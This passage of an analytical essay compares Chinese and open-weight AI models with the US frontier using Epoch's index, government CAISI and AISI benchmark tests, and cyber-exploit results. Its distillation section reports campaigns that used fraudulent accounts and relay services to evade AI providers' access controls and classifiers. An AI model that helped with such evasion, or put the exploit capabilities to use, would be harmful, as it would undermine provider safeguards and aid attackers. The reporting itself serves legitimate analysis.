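| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 9.4 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | GLM-5.1 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | GLM-5.1 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Kimi K3 | 7.1 |
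| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | Kimi K3 | 5.3 |

The average lag is 6.5 months, close to Epoch's seven. Lags since the autumn of 2025 have been shorter than the 8 to 9 months Chinese models took to pass o3 and GPT-5. But the table leaves out records that no Chinese model had passed by 1 September, such as GPT-5.4 Pro, which had then stood for 5.9 months since March 2026.

These figures measure how long followers took to reach the leader's level, so they are a better guide for a leader considering a pause than the age of the follower's current score.

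Kimi K3, the open-weight model that Axios credited with erasing America's lead in July 2026, scored 157.3 when Claude Fable 5 led with 162.5. The stricter rule puts it 4.4 months behind on the day of its release, and the 5.2-point gap also converts to 4.4 months. By September the gap in points hadn't changed, but the lag counted in days had grown to 5.9 months.

### The margin between American companies

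Since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have held first place on the index. By September 2026, the lead had passed from one company to another nine times. OpenAI had held it for about four-fifths of that time, including GPT-4's run of almost a year, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) called a record.

The companies that displaced OpenAI did so by small margins and usually not for long. Google led for 16 days in the spring of 2025, until o3 overtook it, and for 23 days that autumn, until GPT-5.2 Pro did. Anthropic led for 40 days and then for 84 days in 2024, and regained first place with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. ProPakistani reported that margin as one point, 161 to 160, but it is 0.8 in the September edition. Across the nine changes of leader, the median margin over the old record was about 2 points, or less than two months of progress. The exception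 was o1-mini, which beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 6.6 points because it introduced a new kind of model.

OpenAI and Anthropic are therefore close to each other, but the other American companies are not close to them. On 1 September 2026 the best scores were:

| Company | Best model | ECI | Points behind | Months since the frontier passed that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | – | – |
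| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek (China) | V4 Pro (August version) | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6.8 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6.8 |

On this index, the best Chinese developers were about as far behind as the third, fourth and fifth American companies. The lead in the table belongs to two companies, and calling it a national lead hides that. Google's position may be misleading, though, because Flash is its line of smaller models.

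The last column also shows that the stricter rule is unreliable when scores are close. In those cases, the error range is more informative than a lag in days. OpenAI's 0.8-point deficit is far smaller than the error range of either score, yet it counts as 2.8 months because Claude Fable 5 had been out that long. Under the 5% rule, OpenAI would almost certainly not be behind. Similarly, xAI is nearly a month further behind than Alibaba because Grok 4.6 scored 0.07 points below GPT-5.3 Codex.

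First place has changed at least twice since then. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra took it for OpenAI with 166 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Epoch AI also calculates the index for individual fields. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in maths but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. Software engineering is probably more relevant to a scenario about automated AI research.

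In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 169, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November. Epoch's trend had predicted a score of about 168 for that week, with a 90% range that reached 174. GPT-6.2 Astra then roughly tied with Fable 5.2, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes the two as topping the index. The margin between the leading companies was again close to zero, even though the frontier had moved a long way.

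If the frontier has sped up, a given gap in points now represents less time. The record score rose from Claude Fable 5's 162.5 in June to Claude Fable 5.2's 174 in November, a pace of about 27 points a year. At that pace, a gap of 8 points represents three and a half months instead of seven. Some of the rise may come from recalculation, since GPT-6 Astra's score went from 166 to 169, and two records are too few to establish a new trend.

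### Time horizons as a second scale

METR instead measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete about half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A time horizon is easier to picture than a point on an index. According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 points on the ECI corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon when the index launched.

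By that rule, an 8-point gap is 1.6 doublings, so the leader can handle tasks about three times as long as the best open model can. If the leader could handle 12-hour tasks, the best open model could handle tasks of about four hours. At 14 points a year, the time horizon doubles every 4.3 months, so 1.6 doublings take about seven months.

That agrees with the lag calculated from points, but only because the conversion guarantees it. If the gap is G points, the frontier gains r points a year and a doubling is worth k points, the lag in years is

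(G/k) ÷ (r/k) = G/r.

The exchange rate k cancels, so converted scores always give the same lag as the index. Only time horizons measured directly on the followers' models could test that lag.

A point on the index may not always correspond to the same number of doublings in METR's time horizon. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated by 90% on the index in April 2024 and by 40% on the time horizon in October 2024. A point gained after the acceleration therefore corresponded to about a quarter fewer doublings than one gained before it (1.4/1.9 is 0.74). Both scales still show a speed-up in 2024, although *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* suggests that a shared measurement artefact could explain both speed-ups.

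The lags would also differ if followers had a different balance of skills from the leader. A follower that did well on short exam questions but badly on long projects would lag less on the index than on time horizons.

### Tuning and missing models

Epoch AI says its four-month figure may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. Such tuning makes a model's score overstate its capability. If it added 3 points to the best open model's score, the true lag would be about two and a half months longer at the usual pace of progress. Government tests with unpublished questions are one way to estimate this effect.

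As on Arena, the release gap hides part of the leader's advantage, because the index covers only models with enough public results. Unreleased models could change the margin between OpenAI and Anthropic in either direction, because each company may be holding some back.

A model with a high score may also be unable to do a job. Hong tried Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The index can show that one developer reached a given score six months before another, but neither may yet have reached the level of capability at which a scenario's automated research begins.

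## Government tests of DeepSeek V4: the lag on questions developers have not seen

Epoch AI suspected that it had underestimated the lag of open-weight models, because their developers tune them to public benchmarks. Developers can't train on the questions in a held-out benchmark, because its owner keeps them private. In April 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested V4 Pro, DeepSeek's new open-weight model, on nine benchmarks, two of them held-out. CAISI (2026) concluded that V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek had estimated three to six months.

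CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the US Commerce Department. (NIST has since started using the initials CAISSI for it.)

### DeepSeek's own estimate

DeepSeek's figure comes from its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and applies to reasoning benchmarks. V4 beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were four to five months old, and fell slightly short of the newer GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In DeepSeek's internal tests of agent tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps, V4 scored above Claude Sonnet 4.5 and close to Claude Opus 4.5, which was released in November 2025.

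CAISI wrote that, by DeepSeek's data, V4 was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. DeepSeek had not claimed a lag that short, so comparing two months with eight makes DeepSeek look more optimistic than it was.

Some outside readers also thought that DeepSeek's figure of three to six months was low. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* says the gap "feels further" than that. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* treats the figure as broadly consistent with an American lead of about seven months, and suggests that the lead may be growing.

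### How CAISI scores a model

CAISI's method comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. The theory uses one set of answers to estimate both how able each student is and how hard each question is. CAISI treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance that the model solves the task is

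p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task solves it half the time. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. It uses the one-parameter version of the theory, also known as the Rasch model, in which difficulty is the only number attached to a task. Epoch AI's curves also include a slope.

The odds of solving a task are p/(1 − p), which equals e^(θ − δ). The ratio of two models' odds on the same task depends only on the difference between their abilities, because the task's difficulty cancels out. CAISI reports ability in points, and a 400-point increase multiplies the odds by ten. A 200-point increase therefore multiplies them by the square root of ten, which CAISI rounds to three.

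V4 scored 800, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released the same week, scored 1,260. The gap of 460 points means GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4's. CAISI's rounded rate gives about 12. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points, so the true ratio is probably between 11 and 18.

| V4's chance of solving a task | GPT-5.5's chance |
|---|---|
| 1% | 12% |
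| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |
| 99% | 99.9% |

The difference between GPT-5.5 and V4 is largest on tasks that are moderately hard for V4, so average scores over a whole benchmark can make it look small. If a benchmark had equal numbers of tasks that V4 solves 1%, 50% and 99% of the time, V4 would score 50% and GPT-5.5 only 69%.

CAISI converted V4's gap from points to months by finding the American model that V4 resembled, GPT-5 from August 2025. If GPT-5 also scored about 800, the frontier gained 200 points in the six months before Opus 4.6, which scored 999, and another 260 in the two and a half months before GPT-5.5. V4's 460-point gap with GPT-5.5 would be worth 14 months at the first pace and less than four and a half at the second. Counting back to GPT-5 avoids choosing between these paces, but it gives the time since an American model reached V4's level, not the time DeepSeek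 will need to reach GPT-5.5's.

### Results by benchmark

CAISI gave equal weight to the five domains and to the benchmarks within each domain. The last column shows the resulting weight of each of the nine benchmarks used to test V4.

| Benchmark | Domain | Questions | GPT-5.5 | V4 | Gap in points | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | Public | 71% | 32% | 39 | 20% |
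| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | Public | 81% | 74% | 7 | 10% |
| PortBench | Software engineering | Held out | 78% | 44% | 34 | 10% |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | Public | 79% | 74% | 5 | 10% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | Public | 96% | 90% | 6 | 10% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | Held out | 79% | 46% | 33 | 20% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | Public | 100% | 97% | 3 | 7% |
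| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | Public | 96% | 96% | 0 | 7% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | Public | 99% | 96% | 3 | 7% |

V4 was almost level with GPT-5.5 in mathematics. All three mathematics tests use problems for strong high-school students, and OTIS-AIME has only 30 problems, so a gap of three points amounts to one problem. Both models scored so close to full marks that these tests could barely have shown a difference between them.

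V4 did much worse on both held-out benchmarks. In PortBench, which CAISI wrote, a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language, and hidden tests check the result. ARC-AGI-2 tests abstract reasoning. Its owner, the ARC Prize Foundation, calls the version that CAISI used "semi-private" because a few outside organisations may have seen the tasks.

The widest gap was on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 difficult hacking puzzles from a training platform at Arizona State University.

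### Unseen questions or harder ones

Difficulty alone could explain why the gaps are wide on three benchmarks and narrower on the other six. V4 scored below 50% on each of those three and at least 74% on the rest. The results don't establish that DeepSeek trained V4 to look good on public questions, or that the held-out tests measure its true level, because the hacking puzzles are public and V4 did worst on them.

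The two software benchmarks allow a partial check on whether tuning to public tests explains the gap, because one is public and the other, PortBench, is held out. V4 led GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, by one point on the public benchmark and by three on PortBench. That lead should have shrunk if DeepSeek had tuned its model to public coding tests much more than OpenAI had. But V4's deficit against Opus 4.6 grew from 5 points on the public benchmark to 16 on PortBench. DeepSeek may have done some tuning, but these results don't show that it explains most of the gap.

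*How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, provides better evidence. It uses 17 benchmarks, eight of them private, and finds that open models are 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Those ranges are close to CAISI's and DeepSeek's estimates, respectively, so the two estimates may differ mostly because they used different kinds of tests. Tuning to public benchmarks could probably explain at most the difference of about four months between the ranges, since private benchmarks may also be harder or cover different skills.

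### How much depends on the choice of tests

In the newsletter Interconnects, Florian Brand objected that V4's low overall score comes mostly from the three benchmarks with wide gaps. The weights support his objection. Across the nine benchmarks, V4 was 14 points behind GPT-5.5 on a simple average and 20 points behind with CAISI's weights, and those three benchmarks account for almost nine-tenths of the weighted gap. The full calculation covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks, including older ones, so the actual weights were somewhat different.

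Brand also doubted each of the three benchmarks. V4 had attempted only some of the hacking puzzles, and CAISI used its statistical model to estimate V4's results on the rest. PortBench is private to CAISI. CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboards.

Of these, the scoring method matters least. A commenter under *How far behind are open models?* listed the official ARC-AGI-2 scores as about 69% for Opus 4.6 and 85% for GPT-5.5. CAISI's scores were 63% and 79%, about six points lower for both, so its scoring method didn't change the gap between the two models. The estimated hacking score is a bigger worry. The Stanford AIMS Lab warns in its textbook on AI measurement that results are often not missing at random, and that a method for filling them in has to account for why they are missing. CAISI doesn't explain how it chose the puzzles that V4 attempted.

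V4's single score depends on how many tests of each kind CAISI includes, because V4 is level with GPT-5.5 in school mathematics and far behind it in hacking. If V4 had a single ability, CAISI could drop a domain and get about the same gap. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a chapter of the same textbook, lists measurement independent of the particular test among the Rasch model's special properties. But it also lists multidimensionality as a caveat, meaning that a test-taker may have several abilities at different levels.

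This became visible two months later. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the centre tested an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, and found it about as capable as GPT-5.2, from December 2025. That is a lag of six months. But GLM-5.2 and V4 had almost the same scores:

| Benchmark | V4 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% (partly estimated) | 39% |
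| SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 75% |
| PortBench | 44% | 42% |
| FrontierScience | 74% | 75% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 91% |
| Three mathematics tests (average) | 96% | 97% |

CAISI placed V4 level with a model from August 2025 and GLM-5.2 level with one from December, although GLM-5.2 clearly beat V4 only on the hacking puzzles. CAISI had also dropped abstract reasoning, where V4 had done badly, and added ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can turn a known flaw in Google's Chrome browser into a working attack. Part of the fall in the lag from eight months to six could come from the change in tests.

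Small choices in how CAISI runs a test also affect the scores. For GLM-5.2 it used a special prompt from Z.ai on the mathematics tests, and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. That difference is larger than the gap between V4 and GPT-5.5 in mathematics. Brand complained more broadly that CAISI and Epoch AI both use simple, standard set-ups, which show little about what a model can do with tools built around it.

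The five domains also excluded work with long documents. DeepSeek reported that V4 surpassed Gemini 3.1 Pro on academic benchmarks with inputs of up to a million tokens, so a sixth domain for long documents would probably have raised V4's score.

CAISI's response is that it committed to its benchmarks in advance and didn't select them by their results. That rules out the crudest kind of bias, but CAISI already knew from its own tests in 2025 that DeepSeek's models were weakest in software and hacking, so a set fixed in advance could still have favoured American models. Those domains are reasonable choices for a security agency, but they mean that the headline lag reflects abilities relevant to security and is a poor guide to, say, scientific research.

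### A government grading a rival

Outsiders are suspicious of CAISI because the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and because it reports to the department responsible for promoting American industry. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford, who builds open models, accused NIST of turning open science into a security scare and pointed out that the evaluation contained no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or data theft.

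That evaluation's measurements were less dramatic than Lutnick's summary. CAISI ran three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gaps were largest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot had released that month, and judged it the best Chinese model so far but only a modest improvement on V3.1. V4's later results are in the last column where CAISI used the same benchmark:

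| Benchmark | GPT-5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6% | 36.7% | 50.5% | – |
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5% | 40.0% | 40.0% | – |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 63.0% | 54.8% | 56.2% | 74% |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8% | 89.0% | 89.3% | – |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 87.7% | 82.2% | 83.2% | – |
| GPQA-Diamond | 86.9% | 79.3% | 83.8% | 90% |
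| SMT 2025 | 91.8% | 86.2% | 93.1% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 91.9% | 77.6% | 84.3% | 97% |

Kimi K2 Thinking scored within five points of GPT-5 on both knowledge tests and slightly higher on SMT, but it scored 15 and 34 points lower on the two hacking tests. Both hacking tests are public, which is further evidence that keeping questions private isn't what makes these gaps wide. Kimi K2 Thinking also did worse on software and hacking tasks than Claude Opus 4, which is more than five months older.

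V4 beat GPT-5 by 3 to 11 points on all four of the benchmarks in this table that it was also tested on. CAISI still rated the two models equal overall, so V4 must have been well behind GPT-5 on some of the other tests, unless CAISI changed its settings between the two evaluations. The eight-month lag is an average across areas where V4 had passed GPT-5 and areas where it hadn't caught up.

Some signs suggest that CAISI isn't simply biased against Chinese models. In 2025 it found DeepSeek's best model more expensive to use than a comparable American one, but in 2026 it reported that V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. It also reproduced Z.ai's and DeepSeek's own results on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running their models properly.

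But one of CAISI's charts is misleading. It compares the benchmarks in DeepSeek's report with only those from CAISI's own set on which V4 lagged, so the advance commitment doesn't apply to the chart that most readers will remember.

Outsiders can't check PortBench. CAISI has promised to describe it in more detail, but publishing the tasks would let developers train on them, which would make the benchmark useless. The practical alternative is for a second institution to test the same models on its own private questions.

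### The British measurement of the hacking lag

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in hacking ability. In internal tests, the institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

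AISI's main test consists of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen are for people with some technical background but little security experience, 25 for people with one to three years' experience, 19 for those with three to ten, and eight for experts with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each. AISI then found the closed models with a similar success rate and compared release dates.

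The second test uses simulated computer networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

| Test | GLM-5.2 matched | Lag | DeepSeek V4 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
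| 70 short tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| "The Last Ones" | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months | None: below Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |

The range of 4 to 7 months therefore describes GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two. V4 did worse than Sonnet 4.5 on the simulated network, although Sonnet 4.5 was seven months older and wasn't the best closed model at hacking when it came out.

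AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. A model that stops halfway may lack a hacking skill or be unable to follow a long plan. The networks also have no defenders, so success on them doesn't show that a model could break into a well-guarded company.

The result for the short tasks seems solid. When AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens per task and used all 96 of its tasks, each open model still matched the same closed ones. CAISI, using different tests, also found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. Two governments reached the same conclusion separately, which partly answers the objection that nobody can check private tests, though the governments are allies. They have since tested a newer Chinese model together, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

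Whether the lag has really shortened is less clear. The two ranges overlap between six and seven months, the newer one is based on only two models, and AISI hasn't published the details of its 2025 tests. Epoch AI found no clear trend in the general lag of open models over a similar period.

AISI gave the models equal numbers of tokens, but an attacker is more likely to have a fixed amount of money. At the developers' listed prices, a full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4, so the price of one Opus run would buy about 70 V4 runs. Extra runs help only if V4 sometimes fails through bad luck, not if it always gets stuck at the same step, so its lower price shortens the effective lag for some attacks but not others.

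AISI also warned that its figures don't predict how quickly open models will match the newest closed ones. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. In CAISI's July results, GLM-5.2 was still far behind, with 21% on ExploitBench compared with 57% for Mythos Preview. A follower can reach one level of ability four months after the leader and take much longer to reach the next.

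Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August, four months after Mythos Preview, and published its weights two weeks later. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own, the ability that had set Mythos Preview apart in April. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and the two models may not be equally good at building such attacks. Still, defenders who had planned for the low end of AISI's range would have been about right.

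## Kimi K3 (2026): distillation and the dispute over what it explains

The government tests put Chinese models four to eight months behind but didn't show how developers with far fewer chips stay that close. The question became more pressing when Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, because the model seemed to have no lag on some tests. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the answers of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's best public model. If Kratsios is right, part of China's progress depends on access to American models and would slow without it.

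### How close K3 came

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) describes it as almost twice the size of DeepSeek V4 and by far the largest open-weight model at the time. K3 came out 37 days after Fable 5 and seven days after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so scores close to theirs suggested a lag of weeks. It took first place for front-end code on Arena.

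Moonshot AI's claims for K3 were more modest than those in some headlines. The company conceded in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, and Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 noted that 24 of the 35 covered vision or agent tasks and none covered hacking, biology or long documents.

Better evidence comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently. Its AA-Briefcase benchmark gives models realistic office work, such as building a spreadsheet from a large set of files. Artificial Analysis published these results in July:

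| AA-Briefcase | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | 1,543 | 1,574 | 1,501 |
| Share of requirements met | 51% | 56% | 42% |
| Average number of turns per task | 83 | 67 | 50 |

The tasks are private, so Moonshot can't have trained K3 on them. K3 really was close to the frontier at this kind of work, although it took almost an hour per task, about two and a half times as long as Fable 5.

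K3's estimated lag depends heavily on the index. scaling01 put it at 1.2 to 1.6 months on Artificial Analysis's general index, but the estimate was 4.4 to 5.3 months on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using a preliminary score. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, which scaling01 regards as measuring everyday usefulness more than general ability.

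On 23 October Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, which it made by training K3 further. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index, fourth overall and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. K3 had scored 57 in July, but Artificial Analysis then revised the index, and K3 scores 44 on the new version. K3.1 Pro therefore gained 11 points over K3, although comparing the two published scores would suggest a loss of two.

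### How distillation works

In its original form, distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the probabilities that another, the teacher, assigns to each possible next token. If the teacher gives token i a probability of q_i and the student gives it p_i, training reduces

loss = Σ q_i × ln(q_i / p_i),

which is zero when the two agree. If the teacher gives three candidate words 60%, 30% and 10%, the student also learns that the second word was a reasonable choice.

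A rival using the teacher through a website usually sees only the word the teacher picked. The formula then reduces to −ln(p), where p is the probability the student gave that word, as in ordinary training on text. The loss is 2.3 if the student gave the word a probability of 10%, and 0.5 if it gave 60%. The student learns less from each answer this way, so the rival needs many answers. A rival can also ask the teacher to grade the student's answers, which scaling01 counts as a form of distillation.

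Distillation shortens a follower's lag partly by giving it a better starting point for reinforcement learning. A model trained with DeepSeek's method for R1 learns nothing from a question it never answers correctly. Training on the leader's solutions first makes a correct attempt more likely, and the follower can then improve by itself. The leader's answers also show which approaches work, so the follower needs fewer experiments.

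Distillation should transfer some abilities much better than others. A follower can copy how a model writes code or uses tools, because the model's answers show this. It can't easily copy abilities that the leader's safeguards block, such as advanced hacking, or reasoning that the leader hides. Facts should transfer slowly, since each answer contains only a few. The answers also don't reveal how the leader trained its model, so they help a follower approach that model but not build the next one.

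### The accusations

OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed large distillation campaigns early in 2026 and named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, collected Anthropic's counts in SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*:

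| Company | Exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributed to it |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | more than 28.8 million |
| MiniMax | more than 13 million |
| Moonshot | more than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | more than 150,000 |

The operators used about 49,000 fraudulent accounts and often sent requests through "transfer stations", relays that hide where the requests come from. MiniMax reportedly moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release. In September, Anthropic attributed more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot, and OpenAI accused users linked to Moonshot of trying to extract the reasoning of OpenAI's models (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*).

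On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of running distillation campaigns. CyberScoop reported that the agencies dated the campaigns back to 2024 and called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

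DeepSeek finished training R1 with about 800,000 examples, so MiniMax's 13 million exchanges with Claude would be enough to matter even if only a tenth were useful. The 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek are less than a fifth of R1's examples, which is weak support for calling distillation the core of DeepSeek's strategy. However, the counts are minimums and cover only Claude.

Nobody outside the companies has verified the counts, and they don't show how many exchanges ended up in any model's training data. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July Anthropic was urging tighter export controls and warning that unauthorised distillation was closing the gap.

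Distillation is a standard technique, and SCSP objects to the deception used to get around access controls. Distillation is also widespread in Chinese research. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026).

### The replies and the case for efficiency

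China's foreign ministry called the agencies' accusations "groundless" and credited the country's progress to its own science (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*). DeepSeek had already denied training R1 on rivals' outputs. Moonshot didn't immediately respond when Reuters asked about distillation in November, and neither did Z.ai when asked about its delayed model.

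Some analysts credit efficiency. Brendan Burke of the research firm Futurum told Osmonbekov that Chinese developers, short of chips, had found ways to cut the calculations in attention about tenfold. Attention, the mechanism a model uses to relate each piece of text to all the others, takes much more computation as texts get longer. Ameya Kanitkar of Larridin, which measures how companies use AI, said Chinese models handled about 75% of engineering tasks reasonably well at a fifth of the price of American models.

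Moonshot AI similarly says that K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as Kimi K2. It credits a redesigned attention mechanism, the use of only 16 of K3's 896 "experts", or specialised blocks, at a time, and better training methods and data. At Aschenbrenner's rate of half an order of magnitude a year, that gain equals almost ten months of algorithmic progress. Moonshot released K2 a year before K3, so by its own figure it roughly kept up with the trend but didn't beat it.

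Burke's and Kanitkar's points are mostly about cost, and cheaper computation doesn't explain where a model's abilities come from. A developer could be highly efficient and still rely on distillation.

K3's size may explain as much of its performance as its efficiency does. According to scaling01, the head of the coding company Cursor has said that Anthropic's Opus and OpenAI's GPT models are similar in size to Cursor's own model, which has 1.5 trillion parameters. If so, K3 has almost twice as many parameters as Opus 4.8, which it beat on many tests. Moonshot could train such a large model because it rents computing power abroad. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of having access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the United States doesn't allow China to buy.

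SCSP, which wants stronger measures against distillation, concedes that converging benchmark scores can't separate Chinese engineering from copying.

### The joint cyber test

If Moonshot distilled Claude, K3 should be weak where Claude refuses to answer. scaling01 proposed this check soon after K3's launch, without any hacking results for K3. The British and American institutes, AISI and CAISI, published hacking results for K3 on 23 July.

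UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 on the 41 Chrome flaws in ExploitBench. A model earns credit for each stage it reaches, from triggering the flaw to a full exploit, which means running its own code on the target. The institutes also ran K3 ten times on "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated attack on a company network.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
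| Full exploits in 41 tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through the 32-step attack | step 11 | step 17 | 28.5 steps |

The ExploitBench averages and GLM-5.2's lack of full exploits come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

The gap is too wide to be luck. A model with a 7% chance of a full exploit on each task would fail all 41, as K3 did, only about one time in 20, so K3's true rate is probably below 7%, compared with about 49% for the strongest models. K3 did complete the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, while the best models did so in six or seven.

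The institutes called the results preliminary. K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone. They switched off the American models' safeguards to measure what those models could do at full ability. K3 attempted the attacks despite its safeguards.

The Decoder argued that these results support the distillation account. Anthropic's classifiers, which screen requests to Claude, block advanced hacking questions. A data set of Claude's answers would therefore contain plenty of programming and office work but little about exploits, and a model trained on it would score well on general benchmarks and poorly on ExploitBench.

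### Other explanations for the weak cyber scores

An ordinary lag would produce the same result. AISI had estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed models in hacking. By that estimate, K3 should have matched closed models from between December and March when it came out on 16 July. The largest jumps in hacking ability came in April, so K3 would have missed them even if Moonshot had never had access to Claude's answers.

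The distillation account holds only if the lag in hacking is longer than the lag in general ability. It is longer than the lag of one or two months on Artificial Analysis's index. But the lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI falls within AISI's range for hacking, so by that measure there is no extra lag for blocked answers to explain. The case therefore depends on which general index is used, and the ECI is the better choice because it accounts for how hard each benchmark is.

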